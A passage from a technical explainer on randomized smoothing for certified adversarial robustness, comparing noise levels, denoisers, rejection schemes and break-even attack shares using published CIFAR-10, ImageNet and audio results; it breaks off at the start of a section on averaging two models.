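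If 90,000 of 100,000 votes are for "cat" and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 89.7% and the certified radius is 0.63. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound is only 77.5% and the radius 0.38. The classifier is equally robust in both cases, but the larger sample gives a tighter bound and therefore a larger certified radius. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a million certificates could include up to about 1,000 false ones.

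Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, p_A is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

Prediction needs far fewer copies, because the system only has to identify the winner. It compares the two highest counts and abstains if the lead could easily be due to chance. If two classes share all 100 votes and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because most of the abstentions were on pictures the full vote would have got wrong.

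These accuracy figures count an abstention as an error, although passing a picture to a human reviewer may do much less harm than a wrong answer. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can't make the wrong class win, but it can bring the vote close enough to a tie to force an abstention, and an attacker could use this to overload the reviewers.

### The noise level as a dial

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ. The tables, starting with CIFAR-10, show each network's certified accuracy at increasing ℓ2 radii.

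| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

On ImageNet, the certificates extend further:

| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
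| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

A larger σ extends the protection to larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. Sometimes the gain is much smaller than the loss. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.50 adds one point of certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the sampling limit of 3.8σ, which is 0.46 when σ = 0.12. A model with 0% certified accuracy at some radius may still resist many attacks of that size, but the procedure can't prove it.

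Many papers report only the best result at each radius, even if the results come from models with different σ. For CIFAR-10, such a summary would list 83% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 61% at a radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 14% at 1.5. No single model achieves all of these results. The model with 83% clean accuracy has no certificates at 0.5, and the one with 14% certified accuracy at 1.5 has only 47% clean accuracy. A developer has to choose one model, and the best choice depends on how large the attacks are likely to be.

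The σ = 0.25 model has about 18 points less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. If the undefended model gets nothing right under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, the smoothed model is at least 42 points more accurate against them. When all errors count equally, the smoothed model is therefore the better choice if more than 30% of inputs are attacked, and possibly at a lower share. The strongest adversarially trained model in RobustBench's ℓ2 track looks far better than the smoothed model, with 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% under attack.

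Only the smoothed model's 42% is a proven minimum, but that model can't do better under attack than its clean accuracy of 77%. It would beat the adversarially trained model only if someone found an attack that lowered the latter's accuracy from 87.28% by more than another 10 points. Unless the developer needs a proof, adversarial training is the better choice here.

### What an ℓ2 radius says about other attacks

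These certificates give little protection against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, well short of the usual limit of 8/255. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so the same radius covers only 0.33/255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Even a radius of 3.0 covers only about 2/255 on ImageNet.

High-resolution pictures can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling a picture's height and width allows twice the σ and twice the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. However, the ℓ2 size of a perturbation that changes every pixel by a given amount also doubles, so the protection per pixel stays the same.

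### Why the noise lowers clean accuracy

Ordinary networks can't classify very noisy pictures, so their votes are unreliable. When Salman, Sun and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without adapting it to noise, it scored about 10% on clean pictures, no better than guessing among ten classes. To avoid this problem, Cohen and colleagues trained each network on pictures with the same level of noise as the copies used in the vote.

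Training on noise helps, but it also restricts what the network can learn. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that noise above a certain level prevents a network from fitting some labellings of the training examples that it could otherwise fit.

For example, suppose three training examples lie on a line, each a distance d from the next. The middle one belongs to class B and the outer two to class A. An ordinary classifier can easily label all three correctly. With noise, some copies of the outer examples land near the middle one. When σ is above about 0.66d, the best classifier for the noisy copies assigns B such a narrow region that A wins the vote on the middle example. Above 0.85d, that classifier never predicts B.

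The restriction has one benefit. In experiments with random labels, Gao and colleagues found that more noise narrowed the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, but considerably lowered both clean and adversarial accuracy.

### Averaging, not unpredictability

Smoothing protects a picture by averaging over the area around it, not by making the noise unpredictable to the attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* by reusing the same noise patterns for every CIFAR-10 picture. With about five or more copies in the vote, accuracy under PGD was the same with fixed noise as with fresh noise.

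The diffusion purifier DiffPure depended more on variation in its noise. In tests, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, and alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%.

Fresh noise helps an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly. If the system classifies it correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it does so 100 times in a row is only 37%. With fixed noise, the system gives the same answer every time. But the statistical guarantee assumes noise drawn independently of the input, and an attacker who learns the fixed patterns could look for a picture on which those particular votes are misleading.

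### A denoiser inside the vote

A developer can remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it, instead of training a classifier to handle noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) does this with a denoiser D, so each vote is f(D(x + σz)). The guarantee still holds because it applies to any classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network.

Unlike the denoisers in the previous section, D only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the system added, not the attacker's perturbation. Salman and colleagues first trained D to minimize the pixel difference between the denoised picture and the original. They then adjusted it so that the classifier would give the denoised picture the same label as the original. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate denoiser for each σ.

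On ImageNet, this raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, with 60% clean accuracy. When they had no access to the classifier's internals, they trained the denoiser against substitute networks and reached 31%. They also used this version to defend image classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, which customers can query but not retrain. A network trained on noisy pictures still did much better in their comparison, with 52% certified and 70% clean accuracy.

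In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) closed that gap by using a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. They matched its noise setting to σ and ran it for one step per copy. They used large pretrained networks as classifiers, and for CIFAR-10 they also trained the classifier briefly on denoised pictures. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues at the same σ.

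| Dataset and σ | Radius | Trained on noise: clean / certified | Diffusion denoiser: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.5 | 77% / 42% | 91.2% / 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 1.0 | 66% / 22% | 81.5% / 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% / 49% | 82.8% / 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% / 37% | 77.1% / 54.3% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% / 12% | 60.0% / 13.1% |

Clean accuracy is 14 to 20 points higher. Better classifiers account for some of that gain, but much of it remains without them. A WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 85.9% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.25.

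Smoothing at σ = 0.25 lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 5.8 points from the undefended classifier's 88.6%. If the undefended classifier gets nothing right under attacks of size 0.5 and all errors count equally, smoothing breaks even when 7.5% of pictures are attacked. This share falls to 0.8% if errors on attacked pictures count ten times as much. Both figures are upper limits, because the smoothed model may resist more attacks than it is proven to resist.

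Training the WideResNet on denoised pictures raised its certified accuracy from 55.7% to 63.8%. Similar retraining weakened the random defences in the previous section, but it strengthens smoothing because a vote is more robust when the noisy copies get the same label.

Carlini and colleagues found that diffusion models make good denoisers partly because they are trained on many noise levels. A CIFAR-10 classifier got 72.3% of pictures right after a standard diffusion model removed noise of σ = 0.5, compared with 60.1% when the diffusion model had been trained only on that level. Denoising in the usual many random steps instead of one lowered accuracy, because the model added sharp but false detail. A multi-step method that adds no further randomness was more accurate than a single step, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

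Denoising helps least when the noise is heavy, because even a single denoising step may then produce features of the wrong class. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, the best specially trained system in the comparison had 23.4% certified accuracy, while the diffusion denoiser had 13.1%.

### Why a blur or JPEG compression isn't a substitute

Input filters take far less computation than a vote. A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, a median filter replaces it with the middle value among them, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. A mild filter may hardly affect clean accuracy, but it provides no vote margin for calculating a certified radius.

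An attacker who knows about a filter can get past it. For example, a blur that averages over blocks of nine pixels reduces independent random noise by two-thirds, but it doesn't change a perturbation that is the same across neighbouring pixels. The attacker can find such a perturbation by computing gradients through the blur.

In the shopping-agent tests from the previous section, JPEG compression makes up for the clean accuracy it loses once attacks reach a certain share of inputs, which is at most about 20%. This assumes that all errors count equally and that no attacker knows about the compression. Attackers who do know about it cut accuracy to 8.3%, and compression may not help against them at all.

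Salman and colleagues note that more sophisticated attacks soon broke several early defences that altered the input to remove perturbations. They include the feature-guided denoiser by Liao and colleagues, whose strong results came from tests against attackers who didn't know about it. A filter may be worth using against careless attackers because it takes so little compute, but a developer shouldn't count on it against anyone else.

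### What each prediction costs

A smoothed system's running time depends mainly on the number of copies and whether each one passes through a large denoiser. The table gives published timings for 100 copies where they exist, and the other entries are the time per copy multiplied by 100.

| System | Vote over 100 copies | Full certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 0.02 seconds | 15 seconds |
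| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.15 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 0.12 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| Carlini and colleagues, ImageNet | about 2.5 minutes | about 4 hours |

The certificates use 100,000 copies, except the last, which uses 10,000. Cohen and colleagues used a consumer graphics card, and Carlini and colleagues used a faster data-centre processor. At these rates, a million ImageNet predictions take about 42 processor-hours without the diffusion denoiser and about 42,000 with it.

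Most applications don't need a certificate for every input. The vote protects an input whether or not the system calculates a radius, so a developer can certify a test set once and then run only the vote, which takes less computation. Certifying each input is useful when the radius affects what happens next, for example if a bank sends every cheque with a small radius to a clerk.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to make certification much faster. Their method runs the network on the original picture, uses a linear approximation to estimate how noise would change the class scores, and draws simulated votes from that estimate. This cut certification time from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. With one network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a very small computer, the time fell from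 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

The accuracy figures are harder to accept. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report 85.4% clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 and 81.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Real votes from the same kind of network, also trained without noise, gave only 8.4% clean accuracy. Both methods are meant to estimate the same vote, so the linear approximation is probably badly wrong at this noise level. The confidence bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of simulated votes, and the paper's error theorem covers a later step, so neither accounts for the approximation's error. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' figures, the 81.1% is therefore not a proven minimum, and a developer should test such a system with attacks before relying on it.

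### An error in a published certificate

A small change to the voting procedure can also invalidate the proof. AuditVotes, a smoothing method, discards noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) found that AuditVotes puts the winner's share of the remaining votes into the standard radius formula, but the proof needs the winner's share of all copies. If the system discards nine copies out of ten and "cat" wins 90% of the rest, "cat" has only 9% of the total.

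The error matters because moving the input changes which copies the system keeps. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the system discards every copy between −1 and 1 and labels the rest by their sign. For an input at −0.1, the negative class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which gives a claimed radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the vote changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Calculating the radius from shares of all copies gives exactly 0.1.

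Khilji and colleagues then tested the released CIFAR-10 model, which keeps a copy only if the classifier's confidence is above 90%. At a radius of 0.5, the published calculation gives 60.07% certified accuracy and the corrected one gives 32.02%. The same network with no filter reaches 39.17%, so discarding low-confidence copies lowers certified accuracy by about 7 points, rather than raising it by 21 as the published figure implies. They also searched for failures on 128 selected pictures and confirmed that the label changed inside the claimed radius on 12 of them. One such case is enough to disprove the claimed guarantee, but the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole dataset because they selected the pictures.

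### When two certificates can't be compared

A correct certificate may not cover what the developer needs. Audio systems usually adjust a recording's volume and convert it into a chart of its frequencies over time before classifying it, and a developer can add the noise to either the sound wave or the chart. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that each choice gives a valid certificate, but only for changes to whichever one received the noise.

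In one test on environmental sounds, adding noise to the chart certified 68.42% of recordings at some radius above zero, and adding it to the sound wave certified 65.53%. The higher figure doesn't mean more protection against changes to the sound itself, because there is no simple conversion between the two radii.

Even among sound recordings, the same certified radius can give different practical protection. With the same σ, spoken commands and environmental sounds both had a median radius of about 0.008. That was about one part in 16,000 of the recording's strength for the commands and one part in 35,000 for the environmental sounds, both extremely small changes. The largest σ that Park and colleagues tried raised the figure for commands to about one part in 2,000, with 92.1% of recordings still certified at some radius above zero.

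Processing the sound after adding the noise also changes what the certificate applies to. When the researchers cut off values outside a fixed range, the certified share of spoken commands fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. The guarantee still holds for the complete system, including that step, but not for the classifier on its own. They recommend first deciding which changes the application has to withstand, then adding the noise at the point where those changes would occur.

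## When smoothing wins: weak perturbations common, strong ones rare

A smoothed classifier may do well against small perturbations and fail against larger ones, so a break-even share calculated for one attack size can mislead. To allow for many sizes, let w_s be the share of all inputs with a perturbation of size s, so that w_0 is the share of clean inputs, and let A(s) be a model's accuracy at that size. Its expected accuracy is

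Σ_s w_s · A(s),

which is how often each size occurs, multiplied by the model's accuracy at that size, and added up. If an error at size s costs c_s, the expected cost per input is Σ_s w_s · c_s · (1 − A(s)). When all errors on attacked inputs cost the same, the earlier break-even formula still works, with r averaged over sizes.

### Typical curves and some exceptions

Plotting A(s) against s gives a curve for each model. *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) shows such curves for CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 50/255. The undefended networks had the highest clean accuracy but soon fell to zero as the attacks grew stronger, while the adversarially trained ones started lower and declined slowly.

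A lightly smoothed network should have slightly lower clean accuracy than the undefended one but stay accurate under small perturbations, as Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system did at σ = 0.25.

Helland and VanHoudnos also trained networks with a penalty on how sharply the output changes as the input changes, and these did not follow the pattern. Their accuracy under attack was between that of the undefended and adversarially trained networks, but their clean accuracy was the lowest of all. A flat curve isn't always good. With the robustness weight β in TRADES set to 10,000, the curve was flat because the network labelled every picture "ship", which no attack can change.

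Accuracy curves can also cross more than once. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared TRADES with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES had lower clean accuracy (84.9% against 87.3%) but higher accuracy under an iterative attack at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%). It was still ahead at about 13/255 but behind at about 38/255. A developer choosing between them needs to know how often each perturbation size occurs, because a split into "weak" and "strong" attacks is too coarse.

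The same benchmark included random self-ensemble, a relative of randomized smoothing that adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. It was less accurate than standard adversarial training on clean images, at 86.1%, and under the iterative attack, at 23.5%. Against two attacks that only query the model, its accuracy was about 79%, compared with 61% to 66% for adversarial training, probably because the noise spoiled the attacks' gradient estimates. A third query attack reduced both defences to 48.6%, so an attacker who picked the best method would remove the advantage.

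A weak test can understate how much accuracy falls as perturbations grow. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a vision transformer behind a filtering defence kept 76.13% accuracy at 2/255 and 58.62% at 20/255. The attacker didn't know about the defence, and the paper treats the figures as an upper bound.

### Two noise levels and three kinds of input

This example uses the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues. Weak perturbations here have an ℓ2 norm of 0.25, and strong ones have a norm of 1.0.

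| Noise level | Clean | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 22% |
| Change in points | −11 | −6 | +22 |

Suppose 70% of inputs are clean, 20% have weak perturbations and 10% have strong ones. The expected accuracy at σ = 0.25 is 0.7 × 77 + 0.2 × 61 + 0.1 × 0, or 66.1%. At σ = 0.50 it is 59.4%, so the smaller noise level is better.

Now keep the weak share at 20% and let the strong share be t. The larger noise level is better when its gain on strong perturbations exceeds its losses elsewhere:

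22t > 11(0.8 − t) + 6 × 0.2.

This gives t > 30.3%. If errors on attacked inputs count ten times as much as errors on clean ones, the threshold falls to 9.0%. It can't fall below 5.5%, however heavily errors on attacked inputs are weighted, because the larger noise level also reduces accuracy on weakly perturbed inputs.

On ImageNet, a similar calculation with weak perturbations of size 0.5 gives a threshold of 18.3% when all errors count equally. At σ = 0.25, accuracy is 67% on clean inputs, 49% under weak perturbations and 0% under strong ones. At σ = 0.50, the corresponding figures are 57%, 46% and 37%.

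### Certified accuracy understates smoothing

These figures are certified accuracies, which are only lower bounds. The zeros are especially misleading because they come from the limit on how large a radius the procedure can certify.

Cohen and colleagues measured some of this slack by attacking the ImageNet network with σ = 0.25. For each picture that the network classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for a perturbation that would change the answer. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the pictures and within 2R for 53%.

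Since 49% of all test pictures have a certified radius of at least 0.5, roughly 23% would withstand this attack at size 1.0 if the same success rate applies to them. Replacing the 0% with 23% raises the share of strong perturbations above which σ = 0.50 is better from 18% to 36%. This correction is rough, because the 37% for σ = 0.50 is also a minimum and a better attack might break more pictures. But certified figures clearly can favour a larger σ just because its certificates cover larger perturbations.

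The 30% break-even share calculated earlier for the CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 is an upper limit for the same reason. The lower limit is 19%, since accuracy under attack can't exceed the network's clean accuracy of 77%.

Better training can also raise the certified figures. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) trained networks on adversarial examples computed against the smoothed classifier, and these networks were more robust overall than those of Cohen and colleagues.

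### When is the middle option ever best?

Smoothing often gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training and higher adversarial accuracy than no defense. That alone doesn't guarantee that there is an attack share at which it's the best choice.

Each option is a point on a graph of clean accuracy a against adversarial accuracy r. U is the undefended model, S the smoothed one and T the adversarially trained one. A developer could send a random fraction q of inputs to U and the rest to T. This mixture has a clean accuracy of q·a_U + (1 − q)·a_T and an adversarial accuracy of at least q·r_U + (1 − q)·r_T. The developer can therefore reach any point on the straight line between U and T by varying q.

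If S lies below that line, some mixture has the same clean accuracy and higher adversarial accuracy. The expected cost of a mixture is a weighted average of the costs of U and T, so the cheaper of those two costs no more than the mixture and less than S. Smoothing is therefore worth using only if it lies above the line:

r_S > r_U + (r_T − r_U) · (a_U − a_S)/(a_U − a_T).

When it does, smoothing is best within a band of attack shares. The lower edge is its break-even share with the undefended model, and the upper edge is the share at which adversarial training overtakes it:

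p_low = (a_U − a_S) / [(a_U − a_S) + k(r_S − r_U)]

p_high = (a_S − a_T) / [(a_S − a_T) + k(r_T − r_S)].

Below p_low, using no defence is best. A higher cost ratio k lowers both edges of the band, but it can't create a band where none exists, because the condition for lying above the line doesn't depend on k.

The test doesn't require running a mixture, which would be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps submitting the same picture, a weakness that Lucas and colleagues found in other random defences. If half of all inputs go at random to the undefended model, five attempts have a 97% chance of reaching it at least once.

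Here are three CIFAR-10 systems from earlier sections, with attacks of ℓ2 size about 0.5. The undefended model's adversarial accuracy is assumed, and the smoothed model's is certified.

| System | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.25 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| Generalist, trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | 88.10% | 68.07% |

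Smoothing has 91.2% clean accuracy. At that clean accuracy, the line between the undefended model and Generalist is at 36.5% adversarial accuracy, and smoothing is 29 points above it. If all errors count equally, smoothing is the best of the three when between 5.2% and 54.7% of inputs are attacks. If an error on an attack counts ten times as much as an error on a clean input, the range is 0.5% to 10.8%.

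The band depends on which models the developer can get, because the smoothed system uses a large pretrained classifier. Carlini and colleagues' smaller version, trained only on CIFAR-10, scores lower than Generalist on both figures.

The strongest ℓ2 model on RobustBench (95.51% clean, 87.28% under attack) also beats the larger smoothed system on both figures. Even if no attack of this size changed any of the smoothed system's correct answers, that system would be more accurate overall only if more than 52% of inputs were attacks. Smoothing is more likely to be the better choice over some range of attack rates on tasks where nobody has trained a comparable model, or when the developer can't retrain the classifier.

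### How the mix of sizes moves the band

When attacks vary in size, each point's adversarial accuracy is an average over those sizes, so the point moves as the mix of sizes changes. The next table uses Cohen and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, with a weak size of 0.25 and a strong size of 1.0. The undefended WideResNet is assumed to classify 10% of weakly perturbed pictures correctly and no strongly perturbed ones. (Tsipras and colleagues' undefended network had 8.8% accuracy at a size of 0.31.) All errors count equally.

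| Strong attacks as a share of all attacks | Undefended is best | σ = 0.25 is best | σ = 0.50 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 28% | above 28% | never |
| 30% | below 33% | 33% to 82% | above 82% |
| 50% | below 41% | 41% to 58% | above 58% |
| 70% | below 50% | never | above 50% |

The percentages in the last three columns are the share of all inputs that are attacks. Light smoothing has the widest range when strong attacks are rare. Its range shrinks as strong attacks become more common, and disappears when they make up more than about 63% of attacks. The heavier noise is never worth using when strong attacks make up less than 21% of attacks.

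These bands start at high attack shares because the networks lose so much clean accuracy. If an error on an attacked input counts ten times as much, the band for σ = 0.25 runs from 4.7% to 31% in the second row and from 6.5% to 12% in the third.

### Different amounts of smoothing for different inputs

A single noise level is a compromise, so adjusting the defence to each picture may work better. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, studied how much this could help with input filters on ImageNet. For a fixed attack, accuracy rose and then fell as they strengthened the filter.

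With one filter, the best fixed strength gave 72.2% accuracy at an attack size of 0.01 and 55.5% at 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Choosing the best strength for each picture raised these to 83.6% and 70.1%. These gains are upper limits, because Tang and colleagues counted a picture as correct if any of 30 strengths gave the right label, and in practice the right label isn't available for choosing the strength. They also computed the attacks against the unfiltered network.

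*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to randomized smoothing, using a second network to set σ for each picture. An attacker can then target the second network and make it output a bad σ. To limit this, Hase and colleagues also run that network on many noisy copies of the picture and take the median output. They have to compute the certificate for the worst σ that an attacker could cause, which loses some of the benefit of adjusting σ.

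### Attackers choose the size

The calculations above assume a fixed mix of perturbation sizes, but attackers can choose the size. A larger limit never makes an attack less effective, since the attacker can still use the smaller perturbations within it. If nothing discourages large perturbations, attackers will use them, and the developer should judge every defence at the largest size available to an attacker.

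A "strong" perturbation from the examples, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each pixel value by only about 4.6 steps out of 255. People may notice large changes, but visibility can't explain why attacks of this size are rare.

The visibility of a larger perturbation matters only if a person looks at the image. A moderator may spot an altered photograph on a social network, but the shopping agent described earlier acted on visibly altered product photos that no human saw.

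Physical constraints also may not keep perturbations weak. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control every pixel that a camera records, but the sticker has to work from different distances and in different light, which may require a larger perturbation.

Detection is more promising because it can work on changes that people can't see. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained networks to recognize attacked cancer scans. Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.004 lowered the diagnostic model's accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT scans and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. The best detector separated attacked scans from clean ones with 100% accuracy for CT and 90.0% for MRI. Detection was less reliable for smaller perturbations, which also reduced diagnostic accuracy less.

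A detector like this could confine attackers to the perturbation sizes that light smoothing handles well. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 0.004 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.6, so the detector's range starts not far above the sizes smoothing has certificates for. But Joel and colleagues attacked only the diagnostic model, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both.

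How good does a detector have to be? Suppose that it never catches weak perturbations and catches a fraction d of strong ones. An attacker who wants as many successes as possible will prefer weak perturbations if

1 − A(weak) > (1 − d) · (1 − A(strong)).

According to the certified figures for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, weak attacks succeed at most 39% of the time and strong ones may always succeed. To remove the advantage of strong attacks, the detector would have to catch more than 61% of them. With the undefended network, catching 10% would be enough, since weak attacks already succeed 90% of the time. A defence against weak perturbations therefore gives attackers a reason to use stronger ones, so the mix of sizes a developer measured before installing smoothing may change afterwards.

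### Rejecting inputs at a price

Strong perturbations don't have to be rare if the system can refuse to classify them and refusing does little harm. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that can reject an input, for example by passing it to a person. Earlier measures often counted the rejection of any perturbed input as a success. This hides a serious fault when a classifier rejects inputs with tiny perturbations that it should have handled.

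Chen and colleagues therefore give each rejection a penalty, on a scale where a wrong answer gets 1. The penalty is highest for clean inputs and never rises as the perturbation size s grows towards the limit ε. One version sets the penalty to 1 up to a chosen size and 0 above it. Another uses (1 − s/ε)^t, which falls gradually. For each input, the attacker picks the perturbation with the highest penalty, whether for a wrong answer or a rejection.

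The resulting loss is a weighted average over perturbation sizes. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, let e(α) be the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a wrong answer with a perturbation of up to ε, or a rejection with one of up to αε. With t = 2, the average loss is

∫₀¹ 2(1 − α) · e(α) dα.

This gives the most weight to rejections at small perturbation sizes. Unlike w_s, these weights depend on how harmful a rejection is at each size rather than how often attackers use that size, so the developer doesn't have to assume that strong attacks are rare.

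Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary can help even without changing the classifier. Suppose ε = 8/255, and the classifier labels every clean input correctly, with each at least 6/255 from the boundary. The system rejects anything within 2/255 of the boundary. A perturbation smaller than 4/255 leaves an input more than 2/255 from the boundary on the correct side, so the system accepts it and labels it correctly. A perturbation of 8/255 can push an input across the boundary, but by no more than 2/255, so the system rejects the input instead of mislabeling it.

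Chen and colleagues' method approximates this rule by running a small PGD attack on each incoming picture and rejecting the picture if its label changes. They set the method to reject about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classifies correctly. The table gives the average loss for three methods under attacks at 8/255.

| Method | Rejecting perturbed inputs is free | Rejections cost 1 up to 5% of ε | Gradual charge, t = 2 |
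|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT, an earlier rejection method | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| TRADES, rejecting low-confidence inputs | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| TRADES, rejecting when a small attack changes the label | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

An attacker can make CCAT reject or misclassify every test picture, and the rejections require perturbations of at most 0.4/255. The new method avoids this problem and has the lowest loss in each column, but its loss rose to about 0.78 when the attacks grew to 16/255.

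The new rejection rule isn't always the best. On handwritten digits with the gradual charge at t = 2, TRADES had a loss of 0.130 with the new rule and 0.075 with the low-confidence rule. Large perturbations of digits are fairly easy to classify correctly, and the new rule rejected too many of them.

The falling charge also may not match real costs. A clerk takes about as long to check a heavily altered cheque as a slightly altered one, so a developer with a fixed cost per review should use that cost at every perturbation size. Rejection is then worthwhile if reviews cost much less than errors and there are enough reviewers for the largest plausible number of attacks.

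### Robustness to most perturbations

A different way to relax the worst case is to ignore perturbations that are rare among all those of a permitted size. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw perturbations δ at random from within the limit ε and count a model h as failing on an input x with label y only if

P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.01, the model has to be right on at least 99% of the random perturbations. To train for this, Robey and colleagues sample perturbations of each picture and concentrate on those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 they report:

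| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training lowers clean accuracy by only about half a point and gives the best protection against random changes, but it gives no protection against PGD. On the plot of clean against adversarial accuracy, the line connecting ordinary and adversarial training is at 3.8% adversarial accuracy for a clean accuracy of 93.82%, and the probabilistic model is below it. So probabilistic training is never the best of the three when the only threat is an attacker who can use PGD.

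The geometry of high dimensions explains both results. A random perturbation points mostly along the decision boundary. For an image with 3,072 values, a random ℓ2 perturbation of length ε typically moves it only about ε/55 towards a flat boundary. For a simple task with two Gaussian classes, Robey and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy from requiring this kind of robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any ρ above zero but not for ρ = 0. However, an attacker looks for the few directions that the method ignores.

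*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same framework as a bridge between average-case and worst-case training. That description suits sensor noise or poor transmission, where nobody chooses the perturbation. The probabilistic model's average accuracy on randomly perturbed pictures is 93.77%, compared with 91.31% for the ordinary model, so in those cases it would be better once more than about 19% of pictures were perturbed in this way.

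Randomized smoothing also needs a model that is right on most random perturbations, but voting over them protects against attacks too. If a classifier correctly labels 99% of copies of an input with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, a single prediction may still be easy to attack, but no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.58 can change the vote.

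## Combining defences and adjusting the balance after training

A developer who has an undefended model and an adversarially trained one can use both. Picking one at random for each input only gives a weighted average of their accuracies, but running both on every input can do better. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson et al., 2023) averages the two models' outputs. Despite its name, adaptive smoothing doesn't add noise to the input or take a vote over noisy copies.

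### Averaging two models' probabilities

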